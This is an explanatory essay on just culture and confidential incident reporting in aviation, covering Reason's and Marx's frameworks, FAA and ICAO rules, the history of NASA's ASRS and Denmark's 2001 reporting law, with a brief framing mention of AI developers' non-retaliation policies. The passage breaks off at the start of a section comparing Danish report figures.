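# Just culture in aviation and non-retaliation commitments at frontier AI developers

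## What just culture means and what it does in an aviation safety management system

In a just culture, an organisation does not punish people for honest errors they report, but still punishes gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. The idea developed in safety research in the 1990s and has since become part of international aviation standards, national regulations and airlines' disciplinary policies. Its purpose in aviation is to get pilots, controllers and mechanics to tell airlines about mistakes and hazards, since few people will describe their own mistake to an employer who may dismiss them for it.

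The European Union's voluntary code for makers of general-purpose AI models, Californian law and the policies of AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI now also address risk culture, internal reporting and retaliation. The kind of report they protect largely determines whether any of them can do what just culture does in aviation.

### Why airlines want reports of events that harmed nobody

A crash leaves wreckage and flight recorder data for investigators to examine. If a mechanic leaves an oil filter cover loose and a colleague notices before departure, there may be no evidence afterwards, and the airline learns of the error only if one of them reports it. The error may have the same causes as one that leads to an engine failure in flight, and often only luck or a later check prevents that failure.

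David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who came to hospitals from aviation safety, gives an example from a blood bank in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001). A technologist goes to fetch two units of a patient's own stored blood, stops to answer a colleague's question, and comes back with two units from other donors. A computer check catches the mix-up and the patient is unharmed. Marx still uses the error to propose a design change, which is to have staff reconfirm the order after any interruption, much as pilots repeat a pre-flight checklist. A hospital that heard of such mix-ups only when a patient fell ill would learn the same lesson later, after someone had been harmed.

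People do not file such reports automatically. Marx cites Lucian Leape of Harvard, who testified to the US Congress in the late 1990s that 2 to 3 per cent of major errors reached hospital reporting systems. Accident figures cannot make up for the missing reports. Sidney Dekker and Tom Laursen point out in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (2007) that very safe industries have too few serious incidents for anyone to tell from counting them whether an organisation is learning.

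### What happens to a report

A safety management system (SMS) is an organisation's formal arrangement for finding hazards, controlling risk, checking that the controls work and promoting safety. The American rules for it form Part 5 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2025). (The FAA, the Federal Aviation Administration, is the US regulator.)

Suppose the mechanic reports the loose cover. The airline must have a confidential system for receiving such reports and a process for analysing them. It must then assess its safety performance, looking for controls that do not work and hazards it had not seen before. If a second inspection should have caught the cover but did not, the airline moves to what Part 5 calls safety risk management. Its staff describe the system involved, including the people, equipment and procedures, identify the hazard,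 and rate the risk by how severe and how likely the harm would be. They design a control and must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable before introducing it. If another company, such as a maintenance contractor, could deal with the hazard, the airline must notify it. The airline then resumes monitoring and checks the new control as well.

The last step is communication, in which the airline must tell employees about hazards relevant to their work and explain why it acted or changed a procedure. Part 5 does not entitle the person who reported to a personal reply. The FAA goes further for staff in its own airports office. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* describes a scheme in which an employee files a confidential report online and a board of three executives, all bound by signed confidentiality agreements, investigates it. The board sends recommendations to the responsible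 manager, someone monitors whether the manager carries them out, and the employee receives a final report.

### Reason's informed culture

An SMS can have all of these steps and still receive no reports. In 1997, James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, described what else it needs. GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) based its guidance to the industry on his account. GAIN, the Global Aviation Information Network, was a joint effort by companies and governments to share safety information.

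Reason's scheme aims for an informed culture, in which the people who manage and operate the system have current knowledge of the human, technical, organisational and environmental factors that determine its safety. Front-line staff hold much of that knowledge, so the organisation needs a reporting culture, in which people are willing to report their errors and near misses. They will be willing only in a just culture, where they trust the organisation and know where it draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. A learning culture is the will and competence to draw the right conclusions from the reports and make large changes if necessary. A flexible culture lets an organisation reconfigure itself under pressure, often by shifting from its usual hierarchy to a flatter structure.

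Reason treated these as a sequence as much as a list. In his foreword to the GAIN report, he argued that trust leads to reports, which then give the organisation a memory from which it can learn. On this view, a company should settle its disciplinary policy before it buys reporting software.

### Why "no blame" gave way to "just"

Safety reformers in the 1990s promoted a simpler idea, the "no-blame culture". Reason thought it clearly improved on the punitive habits it replaced, since most unsafe acts are slips and lapses that even the best people commit, and punishing them prevents very little. But he objected that it didn't address the few people who wilfully and often repeatedly do dangerous things, and that it gave no method for telling culpable acts from innocent ones. GAIN added that employees would not find an amnesty credible if it covered sabotage or drunkenness on duty.

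The change from "no blame" to "just culture" may have made less practical difference than the slogans suggest. Marx knew of no organisation, even among those that claimed to be blame-free, that would not discipline someone for recklessly endangering others. "No blame" programmes therefore had a threshold too, but staff had to guess where it lay. Marx reprints the policy of one international airline that did state its threshold. Staff would incur no blame unless they had committed intentional violence or damage, had shown reckless disregard for safety or for serious economic harm to the company, or had failed to report. Under this policy, staff could be disciplined for not reporting an error that would not itself have led to discipline.

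Drawing on aviation organisations that had tried to separate acceptable from unacceptable conduct, Reason estimated that around 10 per cent of the actions that contribute to bad events are unacceptable. He offered the figure as a general indication and gave no data, so it is best read as an order of magnitude.

### Two ways of drawing the line

Reason's tool is a decision tree, which an investigator applies separately to each unsafe act in an event. The investigator asks whether the person intended the act and its consequences, whether they were under the influence of an unauthorised substance, and whether they knowingly broke a safe operating procedure. If they did knowingly break one, the investigator also asks whether the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct. If they did not, the investigator applies the substitution test by asking the person's peers whether someone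 else, equally motivated, competent and qualified, would have made the same error in the same circumstances. If the peers say yes, the person is probably blameless, although a history of unsafe acts may indicate a need for training or counselling. If they say no, the investigator looks for gaps in training, selection or experience before considering negligence.

Marx classifies conduct by the choice a person made. His 2001 primer has four overlapping categories: human error, negligence, recklessness and intentional rule violation. Negligence and rule violation are the hard cases. Negligence includes a doctor writing 100 milligrams when they mean 10, which punishment can hardly deter. Breaking a rule may be the right thing to do when the rule does not fit the case. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), an interview on a US government patient safety site, Marx uses three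 categories instead. Human error is inadvertent. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that adds risk but that the person has come to see as acceptable. Reckless behaviour is a choice to put others in harm's way. Under this scheme, the organisation should examine its system after an error, do the same and coach the person after at-risk behaviour, and punish only recklessness.

In the loose filter cover example, the mechanic was refitting the cover on a night shift when a supervisor called him to another aircraft. He came back, believed he had already tightened it, and signed the job off. Nobody was hurt. Under Reason's tree, there was no intent, no substance use and no knowing breach, so the substitution test decides the case. If other mechanics on that shift say they would probably have done the same, he is blameless. Marx would classify it as human error, and both approaches would have the investigator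 examine interruptions on the night shift.

Suppose the procedure also required a second mechanic to inspect the cover, and he skipped that step because everybody on the night shift does. If he was the only qualified person on duty, the procedure was unworkable, and Reason's tree classes the omission as a "system-induced violation". If a qualified colleague was in the next bay, the tree leads to a possible reckless violation, which seems harsh for a habit the whole shift shares. GAIN's commentary softens this by having the investigator consider whether the shortcut had become local working practice. Marx's later scheme covers the case more directly by classing the shortcut as at-risk behaviour. The mechanic needs coaching, and his managers need to find out why the shift stopped doing the inspection.

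This variant matters most in practice. Marx cites one US airline where more than half of maintenance mishaps involved a knowing breach of company policy, mostly through norms that had developed without anyone noticing the added risk. If an airline disciplines every such breach, then when a cover comes loose, staff will report that everyone followed the procedure, even if someone didn't.

In a third version, the mechanic knows what the inspection is for but forges his colleague's initials in the inspection box to hide that it never took place. He faces discipline under either scheme. Marx would discipline him even if the cover had been tight, because he thinks people should answer for the risks they choose, not for the outcomes. Employers find this principle hard to apply. Marx describes a Texas hospital that scored nurses' medication errors for disciplinary purposes, adding 5 points if the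 patient was unharmed and 70 if the patient died. A drunk nurse whose patient was unharmed could therefore keep a job that a careful nurse whose patient died would lose.

### Who draws the line

Both schemes assume that someone competent and fair is answering the questions. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker challenged that assumption in a 2009 article, *Just culture: who gets to draw the line?* He argued that someone assigns culpability afterwards, knowing the outcome, rather than finding it in the act itself, so the decisive question is who has the authority to assign it. The definitions partly support him. GAIN defines negligence by what a "reasonable" and "prudent" person would have foreseen, and people can disagree about that in good faith.

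Marx's own evidence supports this. In the 2007 interview, he described a survey tool that asked hospital staff about the same hand hygiene lapse, committed once by a nurse and once by a doctor, and found radically different views of how to hold them accountable. He also conceded that no one can simply proclaim what is reckless, and that the local culture in effect decides. If so, how fair a just culture is depends largely on the people who run it.

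There are two sorts of reply. The procedural one accepts that someone must judge and tries to settle in advance who that will be and what steps they will follow. Reason wanted organisations to negotiate the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour before any event, and his substitution test gives peers a say in the verdict. In the restorative reply, which Dekker developed in later editions of his book *Just Culture*, the organisation asks who was hurt, what they need and who is obliged to meet that need, rather than which rule was broken and what penalty fits. The person involved remains accountable, but mainly by giving an account and helping with the repair. This suits a mechanic who is appalled at his own mistake, but it is less clear what it offers against someone who intends to keep forging initials. The procedural reply also has a limit, because some of the dispute shifts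 to who sits on the panel.

In an earlier two-year study, Dekker and Laursen followed an organisation that changed who received its incident reports. The organisation, which wished to remain anonymous, ran a safety-critical operation and had 1,400 employees, including 400 front-line operators. At first, operators reported incidents to their line managers, who typically responded with a reminder or some retraining. About six months into the study, the organisation let them report instead to safety staff who were fellow operators and kept their names confidential. Operators then filed more reports, and the reports were more relevant and detailed.

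Surprisingly, operators had admitted mistakes readily before the change despite their fear, because a quick "my mistake" closed the matter for them and for the manager. One operator told the researchers, "I didn't tell the truth about what took place," and said the line manager had encouraged this. After the change, operators said they reported mainly because they felt they could make a difference, more than because they would not be punished. This evidence is weak on its own, since it comes from interviews and archived reports at a single organisation, and the researchers worked closely with the new safety staff. It does suggest that the number of reports is a poor measure of a reporting culture, because a frightened workforce may file many of them.

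### What the rules require of an operator

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the international rules in Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. Under ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), the amended version applies from 26 November 2026. According to Dandy Booksellers' *Annex 19* listing, the third edition has been in print since November 2025. The Annex binds states, though a state may notify ICAO where its own rules differ. States then require airlines, airports, air traffic services and others to have a safety management system (SMS).

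Under the Annex, an operator's safety policy must include safety reporting procedures and state clearly which types of behaviour are unacceptable and when disciplinary action would not apply. The executive accountable for the SMS signs the policy. The Annex's framework for an operator's SMS does not require a confidential reporting system. The duty to protect reports falls on the state, which must keep voluntary reports out of disciplinary, civil, administrative and criminal proceedings unless there are signs of gross negligence, wilful misconduct or crime, or a competent authority finds that release is necessary for justice or safety and that its benefits outweigh the likely damage to future reporting. ICAO also recommends that aviation and judicial authorities agree beforehand how to make these decisions, which is a procedural answer to Dekker's question at the state level.

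ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), a presentation to regulators in the Middle East, reports that the amendment turns an earlier recommendation into a binding standard. The standard requires each state to specify when a company with an SMS may resolve a safety event internally, to the authority's satisfaction. This matters to airline staff because their employer's promise not to punish them gives them little protection if the regulator still can.

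Part 5 is more demanding on confidentiality. An operator must have a policy on reporting hazards, a policy that "defines unacceptable behavior and conditions for disciplinary action", and a confidential system in which employees can report hazards and propose solutions "without concern of reprisal for reporting". Businesses with a single pilot who does everything are exempt from these three duties. Manufacturers that hold both the design and the production certificate for an aircraft must also send the FAA a summary of their confidential reports every six months. The FAA first applied Part 5 to airlines in 2015 and extended the rule in 2024. Existing charter and air-tour operators, and manufacturers that were already certified at the time of the extension, have until May 2027 to comply.

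The recipient of a confidential report knows or can learn who made it but must not reveal the name. If a report is anonymous, even the recipient cannot learn the name. US rules use both kinds. Angle of Attack's *Internal Safety Reporting and Incident/accident Response*, a page from a flight-training company, quotes a separate regulation that requires managers of shared-ownership aircraft programmes to set up an anonymous procedure. Anonymity protects people even from a recipient who breaks a promise, but it sacrifices follow-up. The peer interviews that drew out deeper causes in Dekker and Laursen's study depended on knowing whom to interview.

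Annex 19 and Part 5 leave each operator to define unacceptable behaviour, within whatever its regulator will accept, and operators have defined it very differently. Marx reprints a US airline's policy from 1996 under which an employee who made an error of judgement and told management within ten minutes received a letter in the file and five days' suspension without pay. A second mishap meant dismissal. Read literally, such a policy would meet the Part 5 duty to define unacceptable behaviour and the conditions for discipline. It would breach the ban on reprisal, however, if the airline was punishing the report rather than the error.

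### Error reports, concern reports and whistleblowing

People file error reports to disclose a mistake or a near miss, often their own, and concern reports to allege that a colleague, a manager or the company is breaking a rule or creating a danger. The two groups run different risks, even though both kinds of report may go through the same channel. The confidential system in Part 5, for example, accepts "hazards, issues, concerns, occurrences, incidents".

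A mechanic who reports that he left a cover loose gives his employer evidence against himself and fears punishment for the error. He needs protection for the conduct itself, through either a disciplinary policy that spares honest errors or limited immunity, which is an authority's promise, within stated limits, not to penalise an unintentional violation that is reported. An engineer who reports that her manager is signing off uninspected work has usually done nothing punishable, but she fears that the manager will retaliate. She needs a non-retaliation provision, a rule that forbids her employer from punishing her for reporting.

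Neither protection can replace the other. An employer bound only by a non-retaliation provision can suspend the mechanic and claim, perhaps sincerely, that it did so because of the loose cover and would have done the same however it had found out. A generous policy on honest errors doesn't protect the engineer, because she made no error. Just culture in the strict sense mainly concerns cases like the mechanic's.

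Marx thinks the two kinds of reporting also develop at different speeds. Employees first report faulty equipment, which cannot retaliate, and then one another, at some risk of being ostracised. Only later do they report their own errors, and last of all their own deliberate violations, at which point he would say a true reporting culture exists. He presents this as a natural progression and cites no measurements. If he is right, a company whose staff readily raise concerns about others may still be some way from hearing about their own mistakes.

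Whistleblowing means disclosing wrongdoing or danger at one's employer, whether inside the organisation or to an authority or the public. It overlaps with concern reporting when the disclosure stays inside the organisation, but different procedures apply once it goes outside. US aviation workers are covered by a federal programme known as AIR21. According to the FAA's *What is the AIR21 Whistleblower Protection Program?*, an employee who knows of a violation should report it to a local FAA office or the agency's hotline, and one who is dismissed or otherwise discriminated against for doing so has 90 days to complain to the Department of Labor. That remedy is available only after the employer has acted, so it is of little use to a mechanic deciding whether to report a loose filter cover, who needs to know beforehand how his airline will treat him.

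## How NASA came to run the US Aviation Safety Reporting System

Pilots also need to know how the regulator will treat them. The FAA can fine pilots or suspend their certificates for breaking a rule, even by accident, so a pilot who tells the FAA about a mistake may be giving it evidence for a case. Since April 1976, pilots have also been able to report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), run by NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency. NASA has no power to punish anyone in aviation. The FAA pays for the system and waives certain penalties for people who use it.

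### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood their clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), investigators attributed the descent to a chart that showed the altitude limits poorly and to confusion over controllers' terminology.

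Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, which had recently set up an internal programme for anonymous reports. United warned its other pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) attributes this to the lack of any system for sharing such information with other airlines.

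However, United had notified the FAA, according to *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System* (Finlayson and Ims, 1983), a study of ASRS for the US nuclear regulator. Linda Connell, who directed ASRS until 2018, says in *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information". A crew had reported and their airline had told the regulator, but nobody was responsible for warning everyone else, and immunity for the crew would not have fixed that.

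### From the FAA's programme to NASA's

The FAA first responded by collecting reports itself. Its Aviation Safety Reporting Program began on 22 April 1975, according to Eisenbraun's law journal article *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980). The FAA promised people who reported anonymity and limited immunity, except for accidents and crimes. Connell recalls that the program had received no reports after six months, while Finlayson and Ims put the number at "very few".

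Pilots had reason to be wary of reporting to the FAA. From 1968 to 1971, the agency had run a scheme for reporting near misses between aircraft. After about a year it revoked the immunity it had given people who reported, and reports fell so far that it eventually abandoned the scheme. Participants also believed that the FAA had kept the data to itself, manipulated some of it and left some out. Finlayson and Ims add that pilots did not see the FAA as impartial in a programme that might reveal breaches of FAA rules.

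By Connell's account, the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive reports and proposed NASA instead. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center were already studying human error in aviation and had begun work on a voluntary reporting system. The FAA and NASA signed an agreement on 15 August 1975, less than four months after the FAA had launched its own programme, so the FAA cannot have waited six months without reports before turning to NASA.

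James Dow, the FAA's deputy administrator, insisted on strong immunity despite what Connell calls a "significant bureaucratic battle". The FAA also sought support from the pilots' and controllers' unions, associations of aircraft owners and business operators, and a consumer group. Eisenbraun reports that these groups agreed to recommend the system to their members once the FAA had promised to keep the names of airlines, and the makes and models of aircraft, out of the database. NASA hired a research contractor, Battelle, which recruited retired pilots and controllers to analyse the reports. The system began operating on 15 April 1976.

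### What NASA does with a report

Anyone involved in aviation can file a report, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew, dispatchers, mechanics and drone operators. Suppose a pilot mishears a controller's clearance and climbs 500 feet above her assigned altitude. She fills in a form, online or on paper, describing what happened, and gives her name and telephone number in a separate identification strip. Two specialists read her report within three days, according to *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021), a presentation by the system's director.

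NASA first checks reports for crimes and accidents, which the system excludes. Under the procedure Eisenbraun describes, NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department. It sends reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, and copies the FAA. Both kinds of report are sent with the reporter's name. NASA does not check reports for breaches of ordinary aviation rules.

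If the account leaves something unclear, an analyst may telephone the pilot. In 1979, analysts wanted to call the people who had filed about 16 per cent of reports, and reached about 70 per cent of them. After any call, NASA returns the identification strip to the pilot as proof that she filed, and keeps no record of her identity. Analysts remove names and companies from her account, make the date and time less precise, and replace the airport with the code "ZZZ". Her report is therefore confidential while NASA may still need to speak to her, and anonymous after that.

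The FAA may not ask NASA for anything that could identify a person involved, and NASA may not release it. A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, also bars the FAA from using a report, or information derived from one, in any enforcement action, except for information about accidents or crimes.

NASA passes urgent hazards to whoever can correct them. In one early case, a pilot flying visually at night near Las Vegas descended to 3,500 feet with a controller's permission and then followed the controller's radar directions. He asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. NASA had already received a similar report. It told the FAA, which changed its procedures at Las Vegas. In 1974, by contrast, the FAA had United's warning and did not act on it.

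Hooey says that ASRS is not a whistleblowing system. A mechanic can use it to describe a colleague's dangerous shortcut, and other mechanics may learn from the report. But NASA won't investigate the colleague, and the FAA cannot use the report against him. Someone who wants the authorities to hold a person or company accountable needs another channel.

### What the waiver covers

The FAA may learn of the pilot's altitude error without her report, for example from a controller. It can then investigate and find that she broke a rule. Under the current terms, which Hooey reproduces, it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she meets four conditions:

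- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of aviation law or regulations in an enforcement action during the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

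The waiver removes the penalty but not the finding, which makes her ineligible for another waiver for five years. The waiver also binds only the FAA, so if her airline hears about the error from someone else, it will handle it under its own disciplinary policy.

The first condition is stricter than some versions of just culture. A pilot who knowingly skips a checklist item because everyone at the airline does so has acted deliberately and gets no waiver, although Marx would have the airline coach her. The FAA made comparable exclusions in October 2026, when it issued an order protecting information that companies volunteer through the US Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between industry and government. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes the order, which generally exempts this information from freedom of information requests. The exemption does not cover information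 about possible crimes, falsification, recklessness or substance abuse, and the order does not change ASRS.

### The dispute of 1979

The original waiver was much broader. People had five days to report, and one person's report protected everyone involved in the incident. When the FAA was pursuing a violation, it had 45 days to ask NASA whether anyone had filed a report. If someone had filed one, or if the FAA missed the deadline, it generally took no disciplinary action.

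On 16 March 1979, FAA Administrator Langhorne Bond announced that he would end the immunity and keep only the protection of identity. He told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that immunity had prevented another 116. He said at least one airline was giving its pilots blank forms and telling them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. He also thought the FAA could manage without ASRS because it already knew about most of the problems people reported there.

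Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, replied that about 28 per cent of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not or could not ask NASA in time. He found faults in the FAA's own equipment or procedures in another 40 per cent. ASRS managers examined about 3,300 of the FAA's queries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175. These figures suggest that immunity was obstructing enforcement less than Bond claimed. They don't bear on his objection that a pilot could break a rule "in full public view" and escape a penalty because somebody else had filed a form.

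After a congressional hearing, Bond negotiated a compromise with the ASRS advisory committee, which included the unions and industry groups. From the summer of 1979, the waiver protected only the person who filed the report, and only if they had no previous violation. The deadline for filing became 10 days, and the FAA would now complete its investigations even when someone had filed a report. The FAA also wrote the ban on using reports for enforcement into its regulations. The waiver is still a policy set out in an FAA advisory circular, whereas Denmark put its protection for reporters into law in 2001.

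Reporting continued at a substantial rate after Bond's speech. John Winant, who chaired the advisory committee, counted 16,000 reports in the three years before it, or about 5,500 a year. Finlayson and Ims give a cumulative total of more than 32,000 by some point between April 1982 and January 1983, which implies about 4,200 to 5,200 a year after the speech. These figures are consistent with either a small decline or a noticeable one.

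The number of incidents behind those reports may have fallen further. Eisenbraun predicted that the new terms would produce more reports about each incident, because a captain could no longer rely on the first officer's form. If both now file about one altitude error, NASA receives two reports of the same event.

### What the report counts measure

*The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Corrie, 1997) describes a rise from about 3,000 reports a year to 32,000. The starting figure looks low, since *NASA aviation safety reporting system* gives 1,464 reports for the first quarter of operation alone. The system's designers had expected 2,000 a year. In 2017, NASA received 94,302. By April 2026, it had received over 2.3 million in all and was generally receiving more than 10,000 a month, although it received only 8,846 that February.

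Some of this growth comes from a change in how reports arrive. Many airlines now run their own reporting programmes with the FAA and the pilots' union, and NASA's *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* notes that most of these support sharing their data with ASRS. A pilot who reports to her airline can therefore add to NASA's total. The growth doesn't show that flying became more dangerous, and it isn't a direct measure of trust.

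The total also hides large differences between occupations, so using it to measure reporting culture would miss the fall in reports from controllers. In an early analysis of more than 14,000 reports, controllers had filed 44.5 per cent, or roughly 200 a month. In March 1996 they filed 83, about 3 per cent of that month's total, and their share was still about 3 per cent in February 2026. Reports from flight attendants rose, reaching 1,302 in February 2026. In March 1996, cabin crew, mechanics, military staff and everyone else outside the main groups had filed 33 between them.

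Pilots' motives vary too. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a legal guide for pilots, says that they often file to obtain the waiver. Connell calls it a myth that most do so, and points out that about 42 per cent of reports have nothing to do with infractions. The other 58 per cent or so do, but that figure doesn't show how many of those pilots would have filed without the waiver. A report filed for the waiver may still describe a real hazard.

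The FAA warns users of the database that NASA does not investigate reports unless it issues an alert, that many events go unreported, and that awareness and motivation to report differ between groups. It advises against using the data to establish trends or how common a type of event is, but considers the data very effective for identifying hazards. One credible report of a misleading chart is enough reason to check the chart, but even ten thousand reports of altitude errors cannot establish whether such errors are becoming more frequent, because the number of reports also depends on how many people decide to file.

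More reports do not necessarily mean more learning, either. Connell once told InvestigateWest that NASA's funding for the system had been flat since 1997 and that staff could fully process only 20 per cent of reports. By the time she retired, about 7 per cent reached the public database. Specialists read the rest, but outside researchers cannot search them.

### Whether independence produced the trust

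NASA says ASRS succeeded because reports did not go to the FAA, and pilots would not confide in the agency that punishes them. The best evidence for this is that the FAA promised limited immunity in both 1975 and 1976, but reports began to arrive in large numbers only when NASA started receiving them in 1976. Witnesses told Congress in 1979 that the volume had risen about tenfold.

Industry support also changed when NASA replaced the FAA as the recipient of reports. Most aviation organisations had opposed the FAA's programme, but the main ones urged their members to use NASA's. They also gained seats on a committee that checked how well NASA protected reporters' identities. The pilots' union had objected specifically to the FAA receiving reports, so NASA's independence may have worked largely by winning the union over. Pilots may then have trusted the union's judgement more than NASA's reputation.

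Reporters also saw results quickly. In the program's first quarter, NASA issued 130 bulletins about possible hazards and received replies to 108. Participants in the FAA's earlier near-miss scheme had complained that they never saw the data. Such feedback may matter a great deal, since the operators in Dekker and Laursen's study said they reported mainly because they could make a difference.

The earlier near-miss scheme is some evidence that immunity mattered separately from who received the reports. The FAA received them throughout, and reporting fell when it withdrew immunity. However, this evidence comes from Winant, who was arguing against Bond's plan at the time. The 1979 compromise is a weaker test because it ended the waiver only for people with an earlier violation. Everyone else could still avoid a penalty by filing their own report.

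People will also report to a recipient that is not independent. United's crew did so in 1974, and the airline programmes that now feed ASRS depend on pilots reporting to their own employer. They report under an agreement that usually includes the union and the FAA and gives them limited immunity. NASA's paper acknowledges that such programmes can collect information that might not reach a national system in volume. It also warns that companies may suppress embarrassing reports and that staff may withhold information. This is plausible, although NASA is comparing the programmes with its own system.

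Independence therefore looks more like a good remedy for the particular distrust the FAA had earned than a general requirement. The remedy was also incomplete, because NASA could protect names but only the FAA could waive penalties. In 1979 Bond announced the end of the waiver, against the advisory committee's advice.

Finlayson and Ims recommended a similar system for nuclear power, but doubted that the industry could copy it unchanged. The FAA penalises individual pilots, so they benefit from a waiver of penalties. The nuclear regulator usually penalised the companies that ran power stations, so an individual operator would gain little from a waiver and would worry more about losing a job. They suggested extending immunity to the companies so that managers had a reason to encourage reports. Anonymity would also be harder to protect in a smaller industry. With tens of thousands of flights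 a day, few readers could guess who had written an account of an altitude error, but the United States had only 75 working nuclear plants, and colleagues might recognise the author of a report even after an independent body had removed the name.

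## Denmark's 2001 law protecting people who report aviation incidents

Denmark's aviation industry is small enough for colleagues to recognise the author of an unsigned report. In 2001 the Danish parliament passed a law that required people to report incidents, protected them from punishment if they did, and made it a crime for officials to reveal what they had reported. Report counts exist from before and after the change, so Denmark offers the closest thing in aviation to a test of whether a written rule can produce more reports. However, several other things changed in the same year, which makes the law's effect hard to isolate.

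### The disclosure of 1997

In the 1990s Danish pilots sent the national aviation authority reports of problems in flight. Many of these reports were voluntary, and no law shielded them from prosecutors or the press. In autumn 1997 journalists used freedom-of-information law to obtain reports from one Danish airline. The government described the consequences in its notes to the later bill, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om luftfart* ("Bill to amend the Aviation Act"; Folketinget, the Danish parliament, 2000). Airlines protested, and reports from pilots at Danish companies fell from 356 in 1996 to 205 in 1997, 179 in 1998 and 139 in 1999. The authority attributed the fall entirely to pilots' fear that it would have to release more reports.

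"Entirely" is probably too strong. At the 1996 rate, pilots would have filed about 237 reports by the end of August 1997, before the autumn disclosure, but they filed only 205 in the whole year. Either reporting was already declining or pilots had heard about the request before the press got the documents. The disclosure better explains the later figures, since reporting didn't recover in 1998 and fell again in 1999.

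In *Learning from Incidents*, a 2007 presentation on the system's first five years, Henning Christensen, a director at the authority, recalls that accident investigators also stopped giving it supplementary information. Journalists had obtained the reports of only one airline, but the effects reached pilots at other companies and another public body. GAIN lists among the lessons from Denmark that one breach of trust can damage a reporting system. The law had required the authority to release the reports, so it could not have kept a promise of confidentiality even if it had made one.

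Danish air traffic controllers were not reporting losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, because they feared sanctions, especially if they were partly at fault. In 2000 the chairman of their association explained this on prime-time television, and a parliamentary committee asked to hear the case. The government introduced the bill that December, and parliament passed it unanimously in May 2001. The reporting system started in August.

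### What the law requires and protects

The Act, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om luftfart* (2001), lets the minister require flight crew, controllers, companies, their employees and aircraft owners to report irregularities that matter to safety but have not led to an accident or an "incident". An "incident" here means a concrete danger of an accident. The government's examples included a pilot straying from the intended altitude, a controller's wording that causes a misunderstanding, and a wrongly assembled component that a workshop finds during testing. Anyone who fails to report faces a fine or up to four months in prison. More serious events still go to the accident investigators under older rules.

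Someone who reports an incident as required cannot be punished for it under the aviation rules the law lists. Suppose a pilot climbs above her assigned altitude and the controller notices. If both report, the law protects both, whoever files first. If only the controller reports, the authorities can punish the pilot for the altitude error and for failing to report it, so she has a strong reason to file within the 72 hours the implementing rules allow. The government expected most of these offences to carry fines of only 1,500 to 3,000 kroner, so the state gave up little by waiving them.

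Immunity also solved a legal problem. The European Convention on Human Rights restricts a state's power to make people incriminate themselves, so Denmark could not simply have required pilots to report incidents and then fined them for what they reported.

The immunity does not cover flying drunk, flying without a valid licence or flying an aircraft without a valid airworthiness certificate. Sources disagree on whether it covers gross negligence. *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, an article on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, lists gross negligence as an exception. The site draws on Peter Nørbjerg, head of incident investigation at Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control. But according to the government's notes to the 2000 bill, immunity covers even intentional and grossly negligent acts, provided no accident or incident resulted. The government confirmed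 that reading in a later bill, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om luftfart* (2020). Nørbjerg may have been describing Naviair's own practice.

The government read the 2001 law as more lenient than just culture normally is, because it could spare a pilot who broke a rule on purpose. The law also made protection depend on luck, since if two pilots took the same risk, only the one whose flight ended in real danger would lose immunity. Marx rejects this kind of distinction by outcome. The government had a practical reason to accept it, because it would rarely learn of the harmless case without a report. The government could also remove a type of event from the reporting list if people abused the immunity. Its 2020 bill proposed limiting immunity to simple negligence that others had learned of only through the report, to match the EU rules that had governed most Danish reports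 since 2015.

The Act's immunity clause concerns punishment under aviation law and does not mention employers, even though the government intended pilots' and controllers' reports to be passed to their companies for their own safety work. According to Nørbjerg, reporters are also safe from disciplinary action, but an employer may still retrain them, restrict the positions they work or withdraw their certification if their competence is in doubt. He insists that the purpose is never to punish, but a controller who loses her certification might still see it as punishment.

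The authority's staff, and any outside experts it consults, must keep the incident reports secret. An official who breaks this duty commits an offence under the Danish criminal code. The duty also means that the public can no longer obtain the reports through freedom-of-information requests. The Act applies the same secrecy to material that accident investigators pass to the authority, which addressed the objection they raised in 1997. Before passing the bill, parliament added a duty to publish reports based on the information, so outsiders can read the analysis but not the original accounts.

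The government had considered the opposite arrangement, in which the authority would receive anonymous reports and let anyone read them. It concluded that removing names would not be enough. Readers could work out the airline from the aircraft type, the route or the airports, partly because Denmark's aircraft register was public. Removing those details too would have left the reports of little use for safety work, and with anonymous reports the authority could not have asked the reporter questions. Calling reporters before removing their names, as NASA does, would have solved only the problem of asking questions.

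### Two sets of figures

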